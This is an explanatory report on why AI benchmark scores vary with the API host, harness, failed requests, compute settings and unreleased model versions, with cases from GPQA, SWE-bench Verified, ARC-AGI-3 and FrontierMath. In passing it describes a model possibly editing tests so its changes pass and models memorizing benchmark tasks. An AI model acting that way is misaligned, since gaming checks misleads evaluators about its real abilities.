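A developer usually offers its proprietary models through its own API, but many companies may host the same open-weight model. Epoch AI considers the choice of host the largest source of variation in open-weight models' results. It ran five such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, kept everything else the same and averaged four runs. All five models' scores varied by host, some more than others.

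Epoch AI found several kinds of fault:

- Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits. This mostly affected GLM-4.6 when Epoch AI reached it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts.
- AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks (through OpenRouter) returned some replies that were empty or stopped early, although the model had not reached its length limit.
- SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras allowed shorter replies than they advertised, so some answers ended before the model had given a letter.
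- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter. As a result, gpt-oss 120B performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

The Bedrock fault is the hardest to notice because the model still returns complete answers in the right format. An evaluator who tested only at high effort would have had no sign that the setting had been lost.

The limit on reply length matters on GPQA because reasoning models write long replies. Epoch AI found that a proper test of gpt-oss 120B requires more than 32,000 tokens, and it excluded hosts with lower limits. Moonshot AI's *Best Practices for Benchmarking* recommends eight runs and a limit of 96,000 tokens for its model Kimi K2.6 on GPQA Diamond, but the company's API defaults to 32,768 tokens, about a third of the recommended length.

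Hosts also run models on different software. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five small and mid-sized open-weight models on six programs, with the same prompts, hardware and temperature of 0. On GPQA Diamond, each model's best and worst scores differed by 3.5 to 8.6 points. Much of this could be ordinary run-to-run variation. Small rounding differences can change one token and then everything after it, so each program in effect produces a new run. Under the assumptions of Miller's worked example, six single runs of one model on 198 questions would typically span about seven points.

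On GSM8K, a test with 1,319 school mathematics questions, a small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% on the reference program and 61.9% on Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Chance cannot explain the gap, and Pape and colleagues traced most of it to two of Ollama's defaults. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt and penalised the model for repeating words, which harms step-by-step calculations. Turning off the penalty alone raised the score by 11.7 points. Three of the five models showed almost no difference on GSM8K, so an evaluator who checked the setup with only one of those three could have missed the fault.

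Some hosts also store a model's parameters at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B. The six that used a lower-precision version scored nine points lower on average on AIME 2025. The size of the effect is uncertain because nine points is fewer than three of the test's 30 questions, and the paper gives two different figures for the largest gap between services (9.5 and 12.5 points).

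### Features lost in the programming interface

Most hosts accept requests in the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions API, so an evaluator can test many models with the same code, but this format does not support every feature of every model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. Epoch AI still uses Chat Completions for OpenAI's models.

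The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a much larger effect. Its model M2 alternates between reasoning and using tools, and it works best if each new request includes its earlier reasoning. The standard Chat Completions format has no way to send that reasoning back. MiniMax (2025) published scores with and without it:

| Test | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
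| Tau² (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

Epoch AI cites the 23-point difference as a tau-bench result, but MiniMax measured it on the successor, Tau². MiniMax ran these tests itself and recommends its own API based on the results, so an independent replication would be useful. The mechanism is plausible, though, and retained reasoning also affects scores on ARC-AGI-3. It cannot affect GPQA scores, because each question takes a single request and so has no earlier reasoning to lose.

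In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their consumer chat apps and through the matching APIs. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs. The companies do not disclose exactly which version of a model an app uses, so part of the gap may come from differences between versions.

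Evaluators sometimes have to test a model through its app. In 2025, Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy on FrontierMath Tier 4 by hand because none of them had an API at the time. When OpenAI released an API for GPT-5 Pro, Epoch AI repeated the test with its usual software and got the same score, 13%.

### How failed requests enter the score

Suppose a test has n questions, the model answers c of them correctly, and e requests fail. The reported score is c/n if the evaluator counts the failures as wrong and c/(n − e) if the evaluator leaves them out. Had every request succeeded, the score could have been as high as (c + e)/n.

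In July 2025, Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on the 48 private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4. The model's developer, xAI, paid for the evaluation. Timeouts and network errors affected eight problems. Because the evaluation was urgent, Epoch AI sent those eight straight to scoring, where they generally counted as wrong. Grok 4 received credit for one problem, a score of 2%. If it had also solved the eight affected problems, it would have scored 9/48, or 18.75%.

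A true score near 18.75% is very unlikely. Apart from the failures, Grok 4 solved about one problem in 40, and at that rate it would be expected to solve 0.2 of the missing eight. But the eight may not be typical, because a model is more likely to time out on problems it works on for a long time. The published standard error of 2 points does not include this uncertainty, because it treats the failures as wrong answers.

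Epoch AI also had trouble with two Gemini models soon after their release. If a request still failed after at least ten retries, it marked the problem as incorrect. The last two columns below are calculated from its published figures.

| Model and test | Published score | Failed | Failures left out | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, Tier 4 | 2% | 8 of 48 | 2.5% | 18.75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Tier 4 | 19% | 3 of 48 | 20% | 25% |
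| Gemini 3 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 38% | 10 of 290 | about 39% | about 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 preview), Tiers 1–3 | 10% | 21 of 290 | about 11% | about 17% |

A forecasting question about whether Gemini 3 Pro would reach 20% on Tier 4 would have resolved no on the published score, but yes if the evaluator had left out three failed requests.

Epoch AI normally repeats failed requests until almost none are left. At the time of the Grok 4 run, it allowed 1% of problems to go unscored, and in November 2025 it raised the limit to 2%. The new limit equals five of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and less than one of the 48 in Tier 4. Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times, reviews any remaining failures by hand, and does not publish results distorted by persistent API failures.

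Counting failed requests as wrong answers can only lower a score. A developer that tests a model on its own servers can repeat a failed request, and Moonshot AI tells outside evaluators that retries are "not optional". Failed requests are therefore one of the few technical causes that would consistently push independent scores below developers' scores.

A model can also score zero on a FrontierMath problem if it exceeds the total token budget without submitting an answer. On 13 November 2025, Epoch AI raised the budget tenfold, to one million tokens, because models were reaching the old limit increasingly often. The new rules also force the model to submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens. Epoch AI reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so a score from before the change may be too low relative to later ones.

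### New models and private problems

Technical faults are most common just after a release. Epoch AI found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, then a new model, than the more established Qwen3. A new model may need changes to the software that formats its prompts, separates its reasoning from its answer and handles its tool calls. Hosts often discover mistakes only when customers complain. MiniMax published its warning about dropped reasoning a week after M2's launch, because users were already running the model incorrectly.

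In a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot AI's own API for its Kimi K2 model produced 1,286 tool calls with no formatting errors. The first attempt to reproduce this on vLLM, a program many hosting companies use, gave very different results, according to the vLLM project's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. Moonshot AI now gives hosting companies early access to new models so that they can test their systems before the release.

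Demand for scores is also highest in the first days after a model's release, which leaves evaluators little time to find faults or wait for a service to become stable. Epoch AI cited time pressure for the Grok 4 and Gemini runs, and had no such errors when it later reran Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first independent score of a new model is therefore more likely to be too low than a score from a month later. A forecasting question that closes soon after a release may have to rely on that first score.

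Evaluators can test an open-weight model through the developer's own API, as Moonshot AI recommends. The drawback for private benchmarks is that every request sends a test question to the company whose model is being tested. Epoch AI notes that developers' services often give weaker data security guarantees than other hosts do. For proprietary models, evaluators usually have to use the developer's service or one of its cloud partners.

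To protect the FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on Fireworks, a third-party host, instead of DeepSeek's own API. It first checked that the model performed equally well on both services on public benchmarks. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI tested only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 and retried each failed request until it succeeded. Retrying avoided counting failed requests as wrong answers, but the standard error for 100 problems is about 1.7 times as large as for the full set of 290.

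## The software around the model: harnesses for agent tasks

A GPQA question takes a single request, so the evaluator has little left to do after the model replies. A software repair or an ARC-AGI-3 game takes many requests, sometimes hundreds. Between requests, the harness runs the model's commands and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model sees again. The harness also ends the run. Epoch AI found that the choice of harness affected SWE-bench Verified scores more than anything else.

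### What a harness does during a long task

A language model does not remember earlier requests by itself. Each request has to supply everything the model needs, and this text is the model's *context*. Epoch AI's own SWE-bench Verified harness is a simple loop:

1. The evaluator's software starts a container, an isolated Linux system with the project's code as it was at the time of the GitHub issue. The container has no network access and no record of later changes to the code, since either could give the model the human programmers' fix.
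2. The harness sends a prompt with the issue, the available tools and the token budget. The prompt also forbids changes to the tests. Without that rule, a model might rename a function, update the tests to match, and then fail the original tests that Epoch AI uses for grading.
3. The model reasons and calls a tool, for example to search the files. The harness runs the command, adds the output and the remaining budget to the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model.
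4. The loop continues until the model submits its repair or exceeds a limit. If it exceeds a limit, the harness submits the code as it stands.

Epoch AI provides one tool for running commands and two for editing files. One editing tool follows Anthropic's format and the other follows OpenAI's, because many other developers have adopted these formats. A harness with only one of them could put some models at a disadvantage.

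Long runs use many tokens because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds k tokens, the model reads k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2 tokens over n turns. At 2,000 tokens per turn, 100 turns take about 10 million tokens and 200 turns take about 40 million. Epoch AI allows 2 million new tokens and 20 million "cached" ones, which the model's provider has already processed in an earlier request. The model in this example would reach the cached limit after about 140 turns. Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only when something went wrong, such as a model getting stuck in a loop.

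A model also has a maximum context length, so the harness needs a rule for conversations that grow too long. *Rolling truncation* deletes the oldest messages. *Compaction* replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. The model can also keep records in files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system whose agents write down confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which remain available after the conversation is gone.

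Some evaluators also limit the cost of a run. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, the run exceeded its $10,000 limit, averaging over $180 per game. The foundation then decided to set a maximum cost for each game, according to its post *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. A dollar limit allows an expensive model fewer moves than a cheap one, even if both play equally well.

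### Gaps on SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large, since Bjarnason and colleagues found a gap of at most six points between the best and worst of ten identical runs in their experiments. Epoch AI also found that the harness matters most for weaker models.

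The 11- and 15-point differences are the largest between any two harnesses. The gap between a developer's score and an independent one is usually smaller. OpenAI reported 76.3% for GPT-5.1, while Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* page gives 68%. gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* compares the two figures and attributes the whole gap to the harness.

More pairs come from February 2026, when the benchmark's maintainers tested the leading models with mini-SWE-agent, a small harness in which the model works only through a command line. They used the same system prompt for every model. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the results. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which collects published results, lists the developers' own scores for three of the models.

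| Model | Developer-reported score | Independent score | Harness in the independent run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 68% | Epoch AI's own | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 75.6% | mini-SWE-agent | 5.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 75.8% | mini-SWE-agent | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.8% | mini-SWE-agent | 4.1 |

The developer's score is higher in all four cases, by an average of 5.5 points, compared with a gap of one or two points on GPQA Diamond. Four models are a small sample, but the direction is what one would expect if developers tune their harnesses and independent evaluators keep theirs simple.

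The three models in the maintainers' run all scored lower than their developers reported, by similar amounts, so their order hardly changed. They were within 0.7 points of one another in the developers' scores and within 1.2 in the maintainers', and chance could easily explain differences that small. In this case, the choice of source matters much more for judging whether a model reaches 80% than for judging which model is best.

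For GPT-5.1, the 8.3-point gap amounts to about 40 of Epoch AI's 484 tasks. Each score has a standard error of roughly two points, so chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred, even if the errors were fully independent. But the harness may not explain all of it, because the two runs may also have differed in reasoning effort.

Independent scores also depend on the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.6% in the maintainers' run, but CAISI measured it at 79%, only about two points below Anthropic's figure. GPT-5.2 scored 72.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 74% with Epoch AI's harness, according to gu-log. Those two harnesses are similar in design, and the difference in scores is small enough that it could be due to chance.

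Developers and evaluators sometimes also use different tasks. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems, as it later did for GPT-5. A model that solved 75% of those 477 tasks would score 71.6% on all 500 if it failed the other 23, and 76.2% if it solved them.

The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and calculates that excluding them would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the maintainers' leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Models in the maintainers' earlier runs had solved 11 of the 16 at least once, so not all of them are exceptionally hard.

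An evaluator's own harness can change too. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, containers and token limits, then retested the most important models. Scores for the same models rose significantly, so Epoch AI's earlier SWE-bench Verified scores are not comparable with its later ones. Epoch AI now publishes some results from Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, alongside those from its standard harness.

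Developers' top scores have stayed above Epoch AI's. Anthropic reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, whereas the best score for any model on Epoch AI's GPT-5.1 page is 83%. The two figures may belong to different models, so they do not measure the gap for either one. But a question about whether any model had passed 85% could have resolved yes on developers' figures and no on Epoch AI's.

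OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, usually tests that rejected correct fixes or checked for features that the issue did not mention.

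That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 5–10%. A model that solved every other task would score 83.6%. To reach 87.6%, Opus 4.7 must have solved at least 20 tasks that OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible. OpenAI explains such results by saying that the models were trained on some of the tasks or their published fixes, because all the leading models it tested could reproduce details of them. Memorization can raise both developers' scores and independent scores, so a close match between the two would not reveal the problem.

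### OpenAI's experiment on ARC-AGI-3

Scores have differed much more between harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 than on SWE-bench Verified. A player has to work out the rules of each game from the effects of its own moves, so losing earlier observations or conclusions is especially harmful.

ARC Prize's standard harness sends the model a text version of the game's grid each turn, and the model replies with an action and any notes it wants to keep. In July 2026, OpenAI examined runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with this harness and found two reasons for the model's poor play. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also used rolling truncation, deleting the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 64 by 64 cells, so at one character per cell, the conversation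 could hold at most 42 grids.

OpenAI then ran the 25 public games through its Responses API with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One setting kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other replaced truncation with compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% by the same measure.

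The lower token count supports OpenAI's explanation. With the standard harness, the model had to interpret the game again at each move. When its earlier reasoning was available, it thought for less time before acting. But OpenAI published only a combined result for the two settings, so the separate effect of each is unknown. OpenAI also ran the test itself and used only public games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's new score of 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. However, the Opus 5 figure comes from ARC Prize's testing, which uses the semi-private games. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If OpenAI's settings had improved the semi-private score by the same factor as the public one, Sol would have reached about 22%, which is below Opus 5's score.

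ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he distinguished harnesses designed for the benchmark, which ARC Prize prohibits, from general API settings that any customer can use, which it allows. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if evaluators clearly reported the settings and costs.

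### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize tested both approaches when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It ran the semi-private games with its standard harness and with a provider harness, which it calls the Provider Adapter. The provider harness keeps the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize published the score and cost at every reasoning effort (costs are rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars):

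| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

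ARC Prize ran the tests, so all twelve results are independent scores. This includes the 99.9%, although the provider harness uses features that OpenAI designed.

Astra scored higher and cost less with the provider harness at every setting. Its score with the provider harness and reasoning effort set to "none" was 34 points higher than its score with the standard harness at maximum effort. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the runs with the provider harness used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

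Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by as much as 45 points with the standard harness, but by only about three with the provider harness. This may be because a model that keeps its conclusions needs less reasoning at each move, or because scores so close to 100% leave little room for extra effort to raise them.

Retained reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. If effort "none" turns off private reasoning, there is little reasoning to keep, yet the provider harness still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction, or some other difference in how the two harnesses handle the conversation, may account for much of that gain. Runs with only one feature turned on at a time could show how much each contributes.

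Strangely, Astra also did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort in the standard harness. Perhaps a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps. The difference could also be partly chance, since ARC Prize runs each setting only once.

Published figures for Astra differ slightly. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the provider result at maximum effort, while its live post gave 99.99%. OpenAI also changed several other scores in the post after the launch, mostly for models other than Astra. TNW adds that Chollet gave the standard result as 66% in a social media post, while ARC Prize's table has 62.7%.

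### Comparing 99.9% with 7.8%

Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which suggests an improvement of 92 points in two months. TNW made this comparison in its own coverage and later corrected it. Astra's score came from the provider harness and Sol's from the standard one, so the difference combines a change of model with a change of harness:

| Step | Scores | Difference |
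|---|---|---|
| Sol to Astra, both with the standard harness | 7.8% to 62.7% | 54.9 points |
| Astra from the standard to the provider harness | 62.7% to 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| Total | 7.8% to 99.9% | 92.1 points |

About 55 points come from the model and 37 from the harness. The 37 points also reflect a change in reasoning effort, because Astra's best score with the standard harness was at maximum effort and its best score with the provider's harness was at high effort. Changing only the harness adds 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort.

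The split also depends on the order of the steps. Another order is to move Sol to the provider harness first and then replace Sol with Astra. ARC Prize's table has no result for Sol on that harness, but the rough estimate of 22% above would attribute about 15 points to the harness and about 77 to the model. The two splits differ because the provider harness seems to add more points for Astra than for Sol.

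On either calculation, most of the increase comes from the model. TNW's headline credits the 99.9% to the harness instead of the model, but this overstates the harness's role, because Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with a similar harness. TNW itself calls the like-for-like rise from 7.8% to 62.7% an enormous jump.

### Harnesses built for the benchmark

The provider harness is not specific to ARC-AGI-3, but other researchers have built harnesses for these games, with even larger effects on weaker models. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema. It has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what happens in the game, and use the program to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33%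 with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings.

Part of Schema's score comes from second attempts. Zeng and colleagues first ran Sol at extra-high effort, then used maximum effort to rerun every game that had scored below 80%, and kept the better result. ARC Prize counts a single run and has not verified the Schema scores. The second attempts are unlikely to explain most of the 82-point improvement, but they make the exact figure hard to compare with the others.

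A harness tuned on public games may also work less well on new ones. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had leading models write their own ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, try them on five games and revise the code twice. Across 27 such attempts, the finished harnesses scored anywhere from zero to nearly the maximum. Scores improved more on the five development games than on games the models had not used, so a score from the development games alone would have overstated the progress.

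ARC Prize excludes harnesses of this kind from its official leaderboard and lists them on a separate community leaderboard. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes harness research as economically valuable but cautions against treating the community scores as evidence of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize tested Astra with one external harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

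### A neutral interface or the developer's own settings

ARC Prize argues for a standard harness mainly because it makes models comparable. If every model receives the same information in the same form, a difference in score is more likely to come from the models. The standard harness also tests memory, since the model has to decide which discoveries to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

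Epoch AI warns that evaluators who customize the harness for each model risk tuning it to the benchmark, which would raise the score without improving the model. ARC Prize also cannot read the retained reasoning it passes back to the model, whereas anyone can inspect the notes that a model writes with the standard harness.

OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings that customers use. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products keep that reasoning and summarise long conversations. The standard harness does neither, so it tests the model under conditions that users of ChatGPT or Codex would rarely encounter. Giving every model the same interface can also disadvantage those that rely more on the missing features. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older API that lacked features Anthropic's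 API already offered.

The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's position. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* aims to give people and AI systems the same test procedure. Human players remember why they made their last move, but a model with the standard harness has access only to what it wrote down. The provider harness is closer to the human test conditions in this respect. ARC Prize's finding that Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels also comes from the provider harness.

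OpenAI goes further and recommends that people compare models using tests with its preferred settings. This is harder to defend, because each developer could ask for the same, and the results would then reflect the quality of the companies' software as well as their models. OpenAI also benefits from the recommendation. Its evidence shows that the standard harness greatly underestimates what its models can do in practice, but not that a provider harness is the fairer way to rank models from different companies.

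The provider score is the better guide for a company that plans to use Astra for long tasks, because the company will have access to retained reasoning and compaction. Standard scores are better for measuring how much Astra improves on Sol or a competitor's model. Epoch AI draws a similar distinction for coding tests, where it considers a simple standard harness sufficient for comparing models but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do.

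The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This began as a prompting technique, and OpenAI later built it into its model o1. Retained reasoning and compaction may also become built in. If every major API included them by default, a "minimal" harness without them would be unusual.

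Even a standard harness can change. ARC Prize changed its standard prompt when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, explicitly inviting models to carry notes forward. It did not retest the six models it had already run, because that would have cost about $40,000, so their scores may be too low relative to those of later models. ARC Prize tested both Sol and Astra after the change, so the new prompt does not affect the comparison between them.

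### ARC-AGI-3 scores since September 2026

After the Astra tests, ARC Prize announced that it would publish clearly labeled results from both harnesses on its leaderboard. In its written policy, it says only that it "may report" results under the two conditions. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describe both harnesses. They also limit the leaderboard to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and every Astra run in the table above cost more than that.

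ARC Prize's summary of results makes the distinction harder to see. The ARC Prize list, which runs to 20 November 2026, gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and does not name the harness:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 72.44% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 96.37% |
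| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 100.00% |

The GPT-5.6 figure is Sol's score with the standard harness, and the GPT-6 figure clearly comes from the provider harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came with the provider harness. The scores for Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol are high enough to suggest that they used the provider harness too, but the list does not confirm it.

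Without the missing label, readers can't tell whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra. Its 72.44% put it almost ten points ahead under the same conditions if the score came from the standard harness, but about 27 points behind if it came from a provider harness. Anyone who compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 in this column will also repeat the comparison of 7.8% with 99.9% that TNW had to correct.

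## Unreleased model versions and the o3 score on FrontierMath

ARC Prize could compare two harnesses on GPT-6 Astra because it had access to the model. If a company reports a score for a version it never releases, outsiders cannot repeat the test even if they know every setting. The best-known case is OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025.

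### From over 25% to about 10%

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024. According to a report carried by BusinessGhana, chief research officer Mark Chen said existing models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, while o3 solved over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI ran the test itself, on a benchmark it had funded, as Fortune (2025) reported the following month.

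The announcement contained two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed this out in a comment on the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. He did not know how OpenAI had reached the higher score, but suggested possibilities including extreme amounts of computing, tools, the harness and majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and submits its most common answer. According to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), readers often missed that the shaded bars in OpenAI's charts for its earlier model o1 showed majority votes over 64 answers.

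OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published a score of about 10%, which matched the lower score from December. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini (15–19%) and o3-mini, scored higher in Epoch AI's tests.

### What could explain the gap

The 15-point gap between OpenAI's score of 25% and Epoch AI's 10% is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, so the standard errors are about 3.2 and 1.8 points respectively. The gap is about four times the combined standard error.

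OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, with less test-time compute available and extra training for chat and other products, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said in a livestream that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use, so its benchmark scores might differ. ARC Prize described every "compute tier" of the released o3 as smaller than the version it had tested. "Smaller" here refers to the computing used per answer, so the released model does not necessarily have fewer parameters.

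ARC Prize tested both versions on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test made up of visual puzzles:

| Version and setting | Score on the semi-private puzzles |
|---|---|
| o3 preview, high compute | 88% |
| o3 preview, low compute | 76% |
| Released o3, medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released o3, low reasoning effort | 41% |

The preview's high-compute setting used 172 times as much computing as its low-compute setting and scored 12 points higher. The released model at medium effort scored 23 points below the preview's low-compute setting. Part of that gap comes from seven puzzles the released model returned no answer for. If it had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%. ARC Prize could not get a usable score at high effort because the model returned answers for only 37 of 100 puzzles.

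These results show that the released o3 scored lower than the preview on a second benchmark, but not how much of the gap came from the model and how much from the computing it used. Even at its "low" setting, the preview generated six answers per puzzle. The preview had also trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released model had no direct training on it, so some of the difference may be specific to that test. On FrontierMath, only OpenAI could separate the effect of the model from that of computing, by running the preview at the released model's settings.

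OpenAI used an internal harness, which is just as hard to check. Epoch AI publishes its own prompt, tools and token limits, but it has said that it lacks full insight into OpenAI's methods.

The published figures limit how much of the 15-point gap the different problem sets could explain. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If OpenAI's 180 problems were all among those 290, and all 29 of the released o3's correct answers were on those 180, its score on OpenAI's set would be 29/180, or 16%. The choice of problems could therefore explain at most six of the 15 points. The bound is looser if OpenAI's set included the ten problems that Epoch AI later made public and left out of its own scores. Even if o3 had solved all ten, it would have reached only 39/180, or 22%.

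Both scores also come from a version of the benchmark with many faulty problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. These errors probably lowered the scores of both versions of o3, but they are unlikely to explain why one scored so much higher than the other.

### o3-mini, at 32% and 11%

A smaller model, o3-mini, allows a cleaner comparison. At its release on 31 January 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini at high reasoning effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when told to use a Python tool. OpenAI called the figure provisional, and the outcome of a prediction market later depended on it. Epoch AI tested o3-mini at high effort and got 11%. This 21-point gap is larger than the gap for o3.

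OpenAI published this score on the day it released the model, so the model had no time to change between the two. The words "on the first attempt" rule out pass@k scoring over several attempts. Access to Python doesn't explain the gap either, because Epoch AI's harness also provides it. There is still some doubt about the version, because one mathematician who had contributed problems to FrontierMath thought OpenAI had probably reported the score of its best internal version.

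More computing is the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's higher score. Glazer had seen the reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring run and described it as extremely long. The model used the extra length to catch mistakes and backtrack until it found a solution it was confident in. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get this performance from o3-mini. Epoch AI's own runs were much shorter because its budget at the time was 100,000 tokens per problem.

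The scores by difficulty fit this explanation. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 28% of the hardest tier it tested, not far below its overall score. In Epoch AI's tests at medium effort, o3-mini did much better on the easiest tier than on the two harder ones. Long reasoning may help most on hard problems, although the difference between medium and high effort could also have contributed to the different results.

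OpenAI's announcement also shows how much the harness can change o3-mini's score. OpenAI tested the model on the same 477 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two harnesses, and it scored 39% with the open-source Agentless and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. The 22-point difference is almost the same size as the gap on FrontierMath, but the internal setup was designed for maximum performance and may also have used more compute.

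| Possible cause | o3: over 25% and about 10% | o3-mini: over 32% and 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | OpenAI confirmed it | Possible, but no direct evidence |
| More computing | OpenAI confirmed it but gave no amount | Glazer saw very long reasoning |
| Different harness | Likely, details unpublished | Likely, details unpublished |
| Different problems | At most about 6 of 15 points | At most about 7 of 21 points |

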